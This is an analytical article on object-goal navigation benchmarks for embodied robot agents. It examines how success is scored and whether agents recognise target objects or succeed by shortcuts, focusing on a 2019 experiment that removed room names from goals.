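# Testing whether navigation agents recognise objects or only stop near them

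## How object-finding tasks are set and scored

An embodied navigation agent is a program that steers a body, usually a simulated robot, through a building. At each step it takes in a camera image and outputs one action: move forward, turn, tilt the camera, or stop. In object-goal navigation, the agent also receives the name of a kind of object, such as "towel", and has to find one and stop near it. The main practical reason for studying this skill is that a household robot would need it to fetch anything.

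The task also appears to test perception. Whether stopping beside a towel in an unfamiliar house shows that an agent recognised the towel depends on how the experimenters phrased the goal and what they counted as success. Research groups have made both choices in quite different ways.

### Agents and the buildings they move in

Most of this work happens in simulators. Some load 3D scans of real homes and offices, and others use houses that designers or programs have built from digital furniture. Researchers train the agent by imitation learning, reinforcement learning, or both. In imitation learning, the agent copies a teacher, normally a script with access to the map. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and receives a numerical reward, which often grows as it gets closer to the goal. Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods to train their best end-to-end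 agent on *HM3D-OVON*, a benchmark with 379 object categories in scanned homes. The agent first imitated a script that explores until a goal object is within 3.5 m and then walks straight to it, and afterwards it trained by reinforcement learning. Both training signals concern where to go and when to stop, and neither identifies the goal object in the image.

In a graph-based simulator, the agent jumps between fixed camera positions, or viewpoints. *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) uses a simulator of this kind, built on Matterport3D, a collection of scans with 10,800 panoramic views of 90 buildings. The simulator links viewpoints that are less than 5 m apart. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports 2,206 rooms in those buildings,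 which works out at about five viewpoints per room, though a small bathroom presumably has fewer.

Nguyen and colleagues' agent has six actions: four turn or tilt the camera by 30 degrees, one moves forward and one stops. When the agent moves forward, the simulator sends it to the next viewpoint on the shortest path to the goal if that viewpoint lies within about 30 degrees of the centre of the view, and otherwise to the viewpoint nearest the centre. An agent that faces roughly the right way therefore gets some help with steering, but none with deciding when to stop.

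In a continuous simulator such as Habitat, the agent can stand anywhere on the open floor and moves in short steps, typically 0.25 m forward or a 30-degree turn. Anderson and colleagues recommended continuous movement because it is closer to what a physical robot faces.

They also asked researchers to report how much exposure an agent has had to a building before the test. Nguyen and colleagues trained in 61 buildings and kept 11 for development and 18 for testing. Their "seen" tests set new tasks in the training buildings, where a good result may partly reflect memory of the floor plan, and their "unseen" tests use buildings the agent has never entered. In *HM3D-OVON*, every test building is new, and "unseen" instead describes object categories that were never goals in training.

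### What a goal can be

The simplest goal is a pair of coordinates, such as a point 100 m from the start along one axis and 300 m along the other. A room goal names a room, as in "go to the kitchen". A scene goal, or image goal, is a picture of a place, such as the view from the foot of a bed, and the agent has to reach the spot shown. An object-only goal names a category but no room, as in "find a chair", and any chair will do. A goal can also specify one particular object, such as "the white book on the coffee table in the living room". *GOAT-Bench*, by Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues, is the source of that example and is a benchmark that mixes category names, descriptions and photographs of objects.

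Nguyen and colleagues used training goals of the form "Find [object] in [room]", with 289 object labels and 26 room labels. Such a goal is still a room goal, because it tells the agent which kind of room to look for. In the study's most interesting test, the goal included only the object.

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that map a photograph of a sofa and the word "sofa" to nearby points in a shared space. An agent that has learned to navigate to a goal given as an image encoding can therefore be given a word's encoding instead. Khanna and colleagues describe earlier work that used CLIP this way, as a single encoder for image goals and object goals.

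### Success rate and path length

Benchmarks reduce each episode to a yes or a no. Write $S_i = 1$ if episode $i$ meets the success condition and $S_i = 0$ if it does not. Over $N$ episodes the success rate is

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i .$$

This takes no account of wandering, so Anderson and colleagues proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{S_1 r_1 + S_2 r_2 + \dots + S_N r_N}{N}, \qquad r_i = \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right),$$

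where $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took.

If the nearest towel is 8 m away along the shortest path, and the agent walks 10 m and stops in an acceptable place, the episode contributes 8/10 = 0.8. If the agent had stopped just outside the success radius (the distance within which stopping counts), it would have contributed 0. If the building has several objects of the right kind, the shortest path is the one to the object nearest the start. An agent that begins 2 m from one chair and walks 10 m to another succeeds, but scores only 0.2.

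Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) list several defects of SPL in *ObjectNav Revisited*. An agent that covers 30 m and stops just outside the radius scores zero, the same as one that never moves. SPL does not penalise turning on the spot, so an agent can look all the way round at every step. Scores from datasets with different path lengths are not comparable. For the question of recognition, though, it matters more that both formulas take $S_i$ as given, so whether a score reflects recognition depends on the success condition.

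### The ObjectNav Revisited recommendations

Some early protocols counted an episode as a success and ended it as soon as the agent came close enough to the goal. Anderson and colleagues objected that an agent could then succeed even if it reached the goal by chance. They recommended a dedicated "done" action. The evaluator scores the agent's position when it takes this action, and an episode without one fails, however close the agent came.

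Wu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment*, guarded against lucky successes differently. Their agent is given a room to find and has no stop action. An episode succeeds once the agent is inside the right room and an object typical of that room has filled at least 4% of the image for two consecutive steps. They wanted to make sure that the agent identified the room by its contents instead of arriving by chance. But the rule only checks what is in view, so an agent that drifts into a kitchen and happens to face the right sort of object for two steps also passes.

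Batra and colleagues, a working group from several institutions, then wrote a fuller definition for object goals. Under their recommendation an episode succeeds if and only if four things are true:

- the agent emits a stop action;
- it stands at a place its body could actually occupy;
- it is within a set distance of the object's surface, for which they suggested 1 m to begin with;
- the object is in its field of view, for which a single pixel would do at first.

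They expected later benchmarks to tighten the distance and pixel-count requirements. The distance is measured in a straight line. Anderson and colleagues had recommended measuring it along a walkable path, so that an agent on the wrong side of a wall would not count as near. Requiring a view of the object also rules out most of these cases, since a wall blocks the view.

The group also offered a weaker option, "oracle visibility", which counts the object as visible if an ideal operator could bring it into view by turning or tilting the camera from where the agent stopped. They reasoned that navigation ends where another module, perhaps one for grasping, could take over. The option is sensible as engineering, but it lets an agent stop with its back to the towel and score a success. The group said openly that they wanted to measure whether an agent can get to an object, "and not object detection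 or framing of the object" in its view at the end.

### Success conditions in use

The conditions researchers have applied differ in the radius, the point from which it is measured, and what they require of the camera. The table compares four of them. Two come from competitions that Batra and colleagues describe, one in Habitat and one in RoboTHOR, a platform with matching simulated and physical rooms. Lian and Zhang (2024) used another in *TDANet*, where they trained an agent in the synthetic rooms of the AI2-THOR simulator.

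| Task | Where the agent must stop | What the camera must show |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Within 2 m of a goal viewpoint, along the path | Nothing in particular |
| RoboTHOR 2020 | Within 1 m of the object | The object |
| AI2-THOR, in Lian and Zhang | Within 1.5 m of the object | The object |
| Habitat 2020 | Within 0.1 m of an approved viewing position, along the path | Nothing in particular, but an oracle must be able to see the object from the approved position |

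Habitat's rule uses the smallest distance but is not the strictest. Its approved positions lie up to 1 m from a box drawn round the object, so an agent can succeed by stopping about 1.1 m from that box, even if it is facing away. RoboTHOR allows nearly the same distance but requires the object to be in the picture. The 2 m rule is the loosest of the four, though its effect depends on the room: it excludes most of the floor in a large living room but may exclude no viewpoints in a bathroom that has only two or three.

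Papers from 2026 define success differently. *EvolveNav* (Chai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates on two Habitat datasets and counts a stop within 1 m of the visible target as a success. *OpenFrontier* (2026) uses datasets from the same family and gives Habitat's condition as a straight-line distance of 1 m plus oracle visibility. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) gives the original evaluator's threshold as 0.1 m from an annotated viewpoint and relaxes it to 1 m. If those viewpoints follow the 2020 rule, an agent could succeed about 2 m from the object under the relaxed threshold. *AerialDojo-200K* (2026), a benchmark for object search from the air, requires the agent to stop within 3 m of a point that marks the target, without a collision, but sets no condition on the view.

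Not every evaluation requires the agent to stop deliberately. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) tested the OpenAI model on 50 episodes of a related task, following written directions through a building, and reported a success rate of 52%. Eight of the 26 successes ended because the agent ran out of actions while it happened to be near the goal. The rule that Anderson and colleagues proposed would count those eight as failures, lowering the rate to 36%.

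*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines the oracle success rate as the share of episodes in which the agent entered the success radius at any time, whether or not it stopped there. Comparing this with the ordinary success rate shows how much the stop matters. In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on 3,000 *HM3D-OVON* episodes with unfamiliar object categories. Success required a stop within 0.25 m of a position from which the goal object fills more than 5% of the image. Their camera-only agent came that close in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. In 536 of the 719 episodes where it came that close and failed, it never stopped and used up its 500 actions.

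Liu and colleagues then trained a second copy of the agent that also read, at every step, a correct statement of which objects were in view and how far away the goal was. It succeeded in 89% of the same episodes. They conclude that the first copy could search well enough but could not tell whether the goal was in view or how near it was. The result is consistent with this, but the added text nearly gave the answer away, because one of its distance bands ended at 0.25 m, the scoring radius. Still, with a radius this small, the scores can distinguish getting near the object from stopping for it, which is hard to do with a 2 m radius in a small room.

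The same study found that the official *HM3D-OVON* evaluator often rejects good stops. It credits a stop only if the scene's label matches the goal word, so an agent looking for a couch fails at a couch that an annotator labelled "sofa". Some visible objects are unlabelled or mislabelled, and a manual audit removed 23% of the episodes for such errors. A scripted explorer that uses the annotations succeeds in 72% of all episodes under the official rule, and in 96% of the audited episodes under the corrected rule. A failure on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent did not recognise the object. The corrected rule fixes the labels but, like Habitat's rule, scores where the agent stops and not where it is looking.

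*Embodied Agents Take Control* reports a supplementary score for stops beyond the 1 m limit, which counts the episode as a success if the target category appeared in any of the last three images before the stop. A separate AI model classified the target as visible in 699 of 953 stops, not visible in 129 and uncertain in 125, and no human independently verified these classifications. This score is closer to a measure of perception than distance is, but an object can be in the image without affecting what the agent does next.

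The outcome of an episode alone reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. In *HarnessVLN* (2026), an agent looking for a picture stopped when its depth sensor measured 1.20 m to its target. The benchmark measured 2.15 m to the goal and recorded a failure. The agent may have found a picture that no annotator had labelled, mistaken something else for a picture, or misjudged the distance to the right one. The two distances are consistent with all three explanations. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) describes a run in which an agent following written directions passed through the success radius, reported a fire extinguisher beside a doorway, and stopped 12.3 m from the goal. The agent succeeded in two other runs of the same task.

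Successes are also hard to interpret, because all of these conditions depend on where the agent stopped, and some also depend on what was in view, but none depends on why it stopped. An agent that stops because it sees a towel and an agent that stops in any bathroom can finish at the same viewpoint, with the same towel in the image, and both count as successes.

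## Recognition, proximity and shortcuts

Changing the scene can distinguish an agent that identifies towels from one that stops in any bathroom. Suppose an agent looking for a towel is about to stop in a bathroom with one in view. A tester replaces the towel with a bath mat, keeps the walls, lighting and goal the same, and lets the agent choose again. If the agent stops just as readily, the towel did not influence its choice. If it moves on, its earlier choice to stop depended on the towel, or at least on something the mat lacks.

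Object recognition, in the sense that these tests could detect, is this dependence: the agent's movement or stopping varies with whether the object in view is of the kind the goal names. For stopping, its strength is a difference between two probabilities,

$$D = P(\text{stop} \mid \text{named kind in view}) - P(\text{stop} \mid \text{another kind in its place}),$$

with everything else the same on both sides. An agent that ignores the object has $D = 0$, and one that always stops for the right kind and never for the wrong one has $D = 1$. The definition leaves open what happens inside the agent to produce the difference.

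The result of a swap test also depends on the replacement object. In 19 of the 100 failed runs analysed in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (2023), the agent stopped in front of the wrong object, such as a green toy when the goal was a plant. An agent that makes this mistake might well pass a test that replaces the plant with a red chair but fail one that replaces it with the toy, because its stopping depends on a coarser visible property than being a plant. A good test therefore needs some replacements that resemble the target. It also needs some of the same kind as the target, since swapping a blue towel for a white one should not change the agent's behaviour.

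### Searching, identifying and stopping

A single success rate combines an agent's abilities to search in likely places, identify the object on sight, and decide to stop. An agent can be good at one and poor at the others, and researchers have found several ways to separate them.

Searching is the easiest to isolate because part of it can be tested without an agent. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) measures how well language models predict where in a room an object will be. A robot would still have to choose the room, move through it and recognise the object.

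Wahid, Stone and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Object-conditioned Exploration using Distributed Soft Actor Critic*, instead removed identification from the task. They gave their agent an oracle mask, an extra image that marks the goal object's pixels whenever it is visible. The agent's mean SPL was 0.52 with the mask and 0.28 without it. The gap is a rough estimate of how much having to identify the object lowered the agent's score. It probably overstates the effect of having to tell one kind of object from another, because the mask also makes small, distant objects easier to notice. Even with the mask, the agent scored well below the 0.80 that people averaged when they steered through the same set of homes, so exploration and control accounted for much of the difficulty.

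Some agents contain a separate object detector, which lets researchers check what the agent took to be its target. In *Decide Before You Move* (2026), one such agent succeeded in 422 of 600 episodes, and in 421 of those its final estimate of the target's position was correct. In another 72 episodes it stopped at an object that it had mistaken for the target. A network that turns camera images directly into actions provides no such estimate, so researchers cannot check it in the same way.

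*Ask to Evolve* (2026) reports that in every recorded failure the agent had identified the right target but stopped outside the success radius. In one case, the agent was looking for a bookcase with diamond-shaped compartments and stopped 0.73 m from the reference position, when the limit was 0.25 m. A guide had already confirmed to the agent which bookcase was the target, so the agent did not identify it alone.

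*GG-Nav* (2026) gives automatic rules for assigning each failure to a stage. The rules apply in order:

- exploration, if the target never entered the camera's view;
- grounding, if it did but the model never marked it as the target;
- tracking, if the model marked it correctly and later lost it or switched to another object;
- reaching, if the model kept the right target but ended 1 m or more away;
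- stopping, if it ended between 0.25 m and 1 m away.

These rules need the model's own record of what it marked. Without one, researchers have to judge from the run. *PIRLNav* (2023) annotated 592 failures by hand. In 20% the agent had the object in view but did not go to it, and in 5% it went to a similar object. *ApexNav* (2025) separately counts runs that pass the target without recognising it. These were rare and mostly involved small or ambiguous things such as plants and clothes. But a video of an agent walking past a bed does not show whether it failed to identify the bed or identified it and failed to act.

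Stops at the "wrong" object are also hard to classify. *A Deployable Embodied Vision-Language Navigation System with Hierarchical Cognition and Context-Aware Exploration* (2026) reports that they made up 19.7% of outcomes on one dataset and 8.8% on another, partly because the annotators had missed valid targets. In *PIRLNav*, missing annotations explained 27% of the failures.

Most of these analyses examine only failures, which is a more serious limitation for the present question. A lucky stop counts as a success, so it goes unexamined.

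### Ways to succeed without identifying the object

An agent can find the room that the goal names and stop somewhere in it. Nguyen and colleagues noted that their own agent might have "luckily" stood close to the target this way, because a room has few viewpoints. Their results by object give some reason for the worry. Mirrors were the easiest objects to find in the training buildings, and they suggest this is because mirrors are usually in small rooms and always reflect the camera that scanned the building. A small room makes a lucky stop likely, and an agent could find mirrors by looking for the reflected camera.

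Even when a goal leaves out the room, the object's name can suggest it, as "towel" suggests a bathroom. *Leveraging Large Language Model-based Room-Object Relationships Knowledge for Enhancing Multimodal-Input Object Goal Navigation* (2024) used a language model to score how likely each of 15 kinds of object was to be in each kind of room. The real targets were usually in rooms with high scores. An agent could learn similar associations from training goals that name both an object and a room.

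In a familiar building, the agent may reach its goal simply by remembering the way. Nguyen and colleagues let their agent ask for help from a simulated advisor, which describes the next four correct actions. In the training buildings, an agent that used all its requests at the start ended in the right kind of room more often than one that asked at random times (60% against 55%). In new buildings, it did so less often (30% against 34%). They suggest that in a familiar building, a few correct steps are enough for the agent to finish the route from memory.

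The advisor's descriptions can include the word "stop", so an agent that follows them to the end may finish at the goal and succeed without identifying anything.

An agent can also rely on incidental features of its surroundings. In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) trained an agent in houses where each kind of room had its own wall colour, and the agent learned to look for the colour. They point out that computer-generated houses contain subtler regularities. If the program always puts pens on desks, an agent may learn to find desks instead of pens.

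When the goal is a picture, the agent can compare the picture's layout with its camera image and ignore what the picture shows. *Prioritized Semantic Learning for Zero-shot Instance Navigation* (2024) calls this semantic neglect.

These explanations predict different behaviour when an experimenter changes the task. The table assumes that the agent relies on only one method and that the goal stays the same when the object moves or disappears.

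| How the agent succeeds | Room word removed | Object moved to an unusual room | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the object | May search longer, but still stops at the object | Searches longer, then stops at the object if it comes into view | Keeps searching, or reports the object missing |
| Finds the named room and stops by luck | Success falls sharply | Stops in the named room | Stops in the named room |
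| Infers the room from the object word | Little change | Stops in the usual room | Stops in the usual room |
| Remembers the building | Little change in a familiar building; fails in a new one anyway | Stops at the old position | Stops at the old position |
| Follows an appearance cue | Little change | Stops at the cue, wherever that is | Stops at the cue |
| Matches the look of a view | No change, as an image goal has no room word | Stops at the pictured place | Stops at the pictured place |
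| Follows outside help | Little change while help lasts | Follows the helper to the new position | Depends on what the helper does without a target |

Removing the room word tests whether the agent needed that word, but an agent that recognises towels and one that infers "bathroom" from "towel" should both still do well. Moving the object distinguishes them, provided nobody tells the agent its new location.

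*SEEK* (2024) includes a test of this kind, with a coffee mug as the target. The system estimates how likely the mug is to be in each room and searches accordingly. Its SPL fell when the mug was in a room it had given a probability below 0.5. When the mug was in the least expected place, a storeroom for protective equipment, the system searched the more likely rooms first and found the mug after 25 planning steps. This matches the pattern in the table's first row, since the unusual placement made the search longer but the system still ended at the mug.

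When the object is absent, no stop can succeed, so the experimenter has to score something else. *VLN-NF* (2026) uses instructions whose target is missing from the named room, and the correct response is to report that it was not found. Its proposed system reports this when no detection exceeds a fixed confidence threshold, so a wrong report may reflect a badly set threshold. *Vision to Geometry* (2025) illustrates the matched comparison with a system that finds a Christmas tree when there is one and gives up the search when there is not. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the system responds correctly.

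An agent that recognises towels might still stop when no towel is present. In the tasks that Nguyen and colleagues set, a target always exists and the teacher always stops on reaching it, so an agent with only that experience might eventually stop whatever it sees. A more informative test compares how often the agent stops at the same spot with and without the towel.

### When context becomes a shortcut

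Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Shortcut learning means learning such a rule instead of the one the designers intended. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy drops to chance when the positions change, because it learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

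The network could have used at least three rules to classify the original pictures correctly. It could have judged by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Finding out which rule it used requires a test that breaks one of these regularities, because all three rules would also work on any further pictures from the same source.

An unseen building differs less from the training buildings than the term suggests. Batra and colleagues recommended that training and test buildings come from the same distribution, for example homes. That is reasonable for measuring navigation, but towels are still in bathrooms and ovens are still in kitchens in the new homes. Success there rules out memory of the floor plan but leaves most other explanations possible.

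The definition is harder to apply to an agent that uses common sense. Wahid and colleagues show a run in which an agent looking for an oven headed for the kitchen before it could see the oven, as a person would. Hoftijzer and colleagues distinguish useful knowledge, such as that fridges are in kitchens, from unintended shortcuts, such as that fridges are near tiled floors. The distinction seems right, but it cannot rest on statistics alone, because both regularities may hold in every training house and both can fail. Hoftijzer and colleagues mention that knowledge about rooms would mislead an agent looking for a pillow that is in the kitchen. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

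A clearer way to tell whether context is a shortcut is to look at which decision it controls. If the agent uses the kitchen only to decide where to look first, it will look elsewhere when it finds no oven there, and it only loses time, as it did with the mug. If seeing a kitchen is enough to make the agent stop, it will also stop in kitchens that have no oven, so relying on the kitchen is a shortcut when the task is to recognise ovens.

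An agent might identify any oven it sees but never search outside the kitchen. Its search rule is a shortcut by the general definition, because it would fail to find an oven in a garage, but its recognition is sound. Failure to find a moved object is therefore good evidence against recognition only if the object came into the agent's view.

The mask experiment gives some indication of how far an agent can get by using context. The mask raised SPL from 0.40 to 0.73 for beds and from 0.36 to 0.77 for sofas. It made almost no difference for ovens (0.41 without the mask, 0.39 with it) and lowered SPL from 0.65 to 0.48 for fridges. Finding an oven may mostly be a matter of finding the kitchen. But toilets are just as closely tied to one room, and the mask raised their SPL from 0.04 to 0.28. Wahid and colleagues ran 120 episodes for nine kinds of object, or about 13 for each if they divided them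 evenly, which is too few to draw firm conclusions from the differences. They also required the object to be within 1 m and in the central part of the image, so standing in the kitchen would not have been enough.

### How much luck can explain

Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain the result. They also suggest measuring how well baselines score without using the intended feature. For object-finding, the natural baseline is an agent that reaches the right room and then stops without regard to the object. A simple model gives this agent's expected score.

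Let $q$ be the probability that the agent reaches the right room, and $r$ the probability that, once there, it recognises the object and stops for it. Let $c$ be the chance rate, the probability that a stop made without regard to the object falls inside the success radius. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = q\,[\,r + (1 - r)\,c\,].$$

If the room has five viewpoints and two lie inside the radius, $c = 2/5 = 0.4$. An agent that reaches the room 60% of the time succeeds in $0.6 \times 0.4 = 24\%$ of episodes if it never recognises the object, and in $0.6 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4) = 42\%$ if it recognises the object half the time. With perfect recognition, it succeeds in 60%.

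Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of recognition from the two rates that an experimenter can measure:

$$r = \frac{P(\text{success})/q - c}{1 - c}.$$

The estimate of $r$ is very sensitive to $c$. With $q = 0.6$, a success rate of 42% implies $r = 0.5$ if $c = 0.4$, $r = 0.25$ if $c = 0.6$, and $r = 0$ if $c = 0.7$. In a bathroom where every viewpoint lies inside the radius, $c = 1$ and the success rate equals $q$ whatever the agent can recognise, so running more episodes in such rooms provides no information about recognition.

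The model assumes that an agent which recognises the object always stops close enough, which the bookcase example contradicts, and that the evaluator accepts every good stop. If either assumption fails, the estimate of $r$ will be too low. But an agent that does not recognise the object can still beat the chance rate, for example by learning that towels usually hang near the basin and stopping there. The formula would count this improvement over chance as recognition, making the estimate too high.

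Nguyen and colleagues place a goal at the viewpoint nearest to each matching object in the room, so at least one viewpoint always counts. A room with several chairs has several goals, which raises $c$ for common objects. Their 2 m radius may also extend through a doorway, so an agent could succeed from the corridor, which the model treats as impossible.

The model also treats reaching the room and recognising the object as separate events. If the goal names no room, an agent may choose a room because it has glimpsed a towel through the door. Recognition has then contributed to $q$, so $r$ understates recognition.

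Averaging over rooms is also a problem, because small rooms may be both easier to find and easier to succeed in by luck. Nguyen and colleagues say that objects in bathrooms are easier to find because bathrooms are usually small and have similar layouts and positions from house to house. Suppose that half the episodes have targets in bathrooms, with $q = 0.8$ and $c = 0.7$, and half in living rooms, with $q = 0.4$ and $c = 0.1$. An agent with no recognition succeeds in 56% of the first half and 4% of the second, or 30% overall. The averages are $q = 0.6$ and $c = 0.4$, as in the earlier example, and the formula gives 24% for an agent with no recognition. An experimenter who used these averages would wrongly conclude that the agent recognises the object about one time in six.

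## The 2019 test that removed the room from the goal

Nguyen and colleagues tested for lucky stops by changing the goal instead of the building. They trained an agent on room goals, then gave it object-only goals without further training. An agent that could only find the named room should do badly on these. The team presented the results in June 2019 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference.

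The transfer test takes up one paragraph and a three-row table in a paper mostly about how an agent can learn to ask for help when it is lost. Every agent in the test could ask an advisor for directions, so the scores reflect both the agent's own ability and the advisor's help.

### What the agent sees and how it learns

The agent has no map and no reading of its position. It sees the building only through its camera, and each image passes through ResNet-152, a network that other researchers had already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. ResNet-152 reduces the image to 2,048 numbers, each an average over the whole picture. Navigation training leaves this network unchanged. During that training, the agent had to learn which patterns in those numbers go with words such as "towel" and "kitchen", and what to do when they appear.

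One recurrent network, which handles a sequence one item at a time, processes the goal word by word. Another chooses an action at each step from the current image, the previous action and its memory of the episode so far. Both learn by imitation. At every step, a teacher supplies the next action on the shortest path to a goal viewpoint, and training makes that action more probable. During training, the agent mostly follows its own choices, so it also gets corrections in places it reached by mistake.

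The teacher stops when it reaches a goal viewpoint, whichever way the camera is pointing. Nguyen and colleagues note that the agent may not be facing the object when the route ends. The agent therefore probably learned to stop partly from examples that did not show the object.

### How the advisor helps

The advisor is a script that knows the building, the agent's position and the goal. Unlike the teacher, it is available during testing as well as training. A request for help works as follows:

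1. The agent computes provisional probabilities for its next action.
2. A separate network takes these probabilities, the current image, the agent's memory and the number of requests left, and decides whether to ask for help.
3. If the agent asks, the advisor works out the next four actions on the shortest path to a goal.
4. The advisor puts them into words and merges repeated actions. Two 30-degree turns to the left and two moves forward become "turn 60 degrees left, go forward 2 steps".
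5. The agent adds this text to the front of the original goal, reads the two together and chooses its action.

During training, the agent takes the teacher's actions for the four steps the advisor has described, so it never strays from the directions. During testing, it has to follow the directions itself.

The number of requests depends on the time budget $T$, which is the number of actions the agent may take. Nguyen and colleagues set the help to cover 40% of that time on average. Since each request covers four actions, the average number of requests is

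$$B = \frac{0.4\,T}{4} = \frac{T}{10}.$$

With the maximum budget of 25 actions, this gives 2.5 requests, so the agent gets two in half of its runs and three in the other half. In testing, the time budget for a room goal is based on the length of training routes between the same two kinds of room. For an object-only goal, it is based on the length of training routes from the same kind of starting room to the same kind of object.

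A side experiment suggests how well the agent followed directions. Nguyen and colleagues trained another agent whose advisor supplied the same text but also took over the controls for the four steps. In unseen buildings it succeeded in 34.56% of tasks, against 34.50% for the agent that had to act on the text itself. They chose versions of the two agents with similar success rates on development tasks in familiar buildings, but this did not guarantee similar scores in new ones. The agent seems to have benefited about as much from a description of four correct actions as from having the advisor carry them out.

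### When the agent asks

The paper compares five rules for deciding when to ask. In each case the agent uses the same rule in training and testing.

- *None*: the agent never asks.
- *First*: it asks continuously from the start until it has used all its requests.
- *Random*: it spends its requests at randomly chosen steps.
- *Learned*: a network decides, after training to imitate a script that has access to the map.
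- *Teacher*: the script itself decides, even during testing.

The script requests help if any of five conditions holds: the agent is more than 8 m from the shortest path; its action probabilities are close to uniform; it has stayed at the same viewpoint for nine steps; it has at least as many requests left as steps; or it is at a goal viewpoint but its most probable action is to move forward.

The last condition complicates a test of recognition because it trains the agent to ask for help just when it is about to walk away from the object, and the advisor would then answer "stop". But it probably contributed little to the agent's success. When Nguyen and colleagues used only the three conditions that do not require the map, the agent succeeded in 35.52% of tasks with room goals in unseen buildings, slightly more than the 34.50% it achieved with all five. With only the other two conditions,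 it succeeded in at most 8.78%. The researchers describe those two as very difficult to learn from so few buildings.

The agent with learned help also made more than half of its requests in the first 20% of its steps. Directions given that early can include the final stop only if the route is short, so the agent often had to decide for itself where to stop. Recognition could therefore still have had some effect on the result.

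### The two sets of goals

Nguyen and colleagues built two datasets from the object and room labels in Matterport3D. They first dropped labels that occurred fewer than five times, were hard to recognise, such as "door frame", or were of little interest, such as "window". The goals in one of the datasets, ASKNAV, name both an object and a room. If a building has several rooms of the named type, the goal reads "in one of the bathrooms" instead of "in the bathroom", and an object in any of them counts.

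In NOROOM, the goals name only the object, and any instance of it in the building counts. The success radius is 2 m in both datasets. The table gives the number of tasks in each part, with the total number of goal viewpoints in brackets.

| Part | ASKNAV: object and room | NOROOM: object only |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 94,798 (139,757) | 78,011 (136,835) |
| Development, seen buildings | 4,874 (7,768) | 5,018 (9,966) |
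| Development, unseen buildings | 5,005 (8,245) | 5,003 (9,318) |
| Test, seen buildings | 4,917 (7,470) | 5,014 (9,733) |
| Test, unseen buildings | 5,001 (7,537) | 5,010 (10,148) |

Test tasks in unseen buildings have an average of about 1.5 goal viewpoints in ASKNAV and 2.0 in NOROOM, because NOROOM also counts matching objects, such as towels, in other rooms. Nguyen and colleagues kept the total number of goal viewpoints similar in the two training sets by sampling up to 12 starting positions per object for NOROOM, compared with five for ASKNAV.

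The researchers discarded tasks that started at a viewpoint next to a goal, and tasks that the teacher could finish in fewer than 5 actions or only in more than 25. The first rule should remove nearly all the tasks in which an agent could succeed without leaving its starting viewpoint. About 85% of the ASKNAV routes need at least 10 actions, but turns count as actions, so a 10-action route may involve only a few moves between viewpoints. Many routes start in hallways, which are spacious and contain many viewpoints, and most end in rooms full of objects, such as bedrooms, kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms.

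### Results when the goal named the room

Nguyen and colleagues report the success rate and the room-finding rate on ASKNAV. The room-finding rate is the share of tasks in which the agent ended in the right kind of room, whether or not it was near the object.

| Help policy | Success, seen | Right room, seen | Success, unseen | Right room, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.39% | 48.97% | 6.36% | 14.34% |
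| First | 40.33% | 59.64% | 20.00% | 30.23% |
| Random | 42.98% | 54.61% | 25.05% | 33.72% |
| Learned | 52.09% | 64.84% | 34.50% | 44.50% |
| Teacher | 52.26% | 65.42% | 34.95% | 44.85% |

Without help in new buildings, the agent ended in the right kind of room about one time in seven and succeeded about one time in sixteen. When a trained network chose when to ask for help, the success rate rose by 28 percentage points in new buildings and 24 points in familiar ones. Letting the network choose raised the success rate by nine points more than asking at random moments, and the network did almost as well as the script it was trained to imitate.

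Asking straight away was the least effective way to use the requests, possibly because the directions overlapped. If the agent asked at each of its first three steps, the three answers together covered only six actions, whereas well-spaced requests could have covered twelve.

With learned help in unseen buildings, the agent's success rate was more than three-quarters of its room-finding rate. This suggests that an agent that reached the right kind of room usually also ended near the object. Good recognition would produce this pattern, but so would stopping anywhere in the room, because most of the rooms are small. Nguyen and colleagues were worried about the second possibility.

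### Results when the goal left the room out

To check, they took the agent that had trained on ASKNAV with learned help and tested it on NOROOM. They compared it with two agents that had trained on NOROOM itself, one with random help and one with learned help. These are the success rates on the NOROOM tests:

| Training goals | Help policy | Seen buildings | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only (NOROOM) | Random | 43.69% | 33.41% |
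| Object only (NOROOM) | Learned | 53.71% | 44.77% |
| Object and room (ASKNAV) | Learned | 53.85% | 41.63% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the agent trained with room names "learns to recognize objects". Their reason is that it beat the agent with random help by about 10 points in seen buildings and 8 in unseen ones, even though the agent with random help had trained specifically on object-only goals. The two agents also differed in when they asked for help, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

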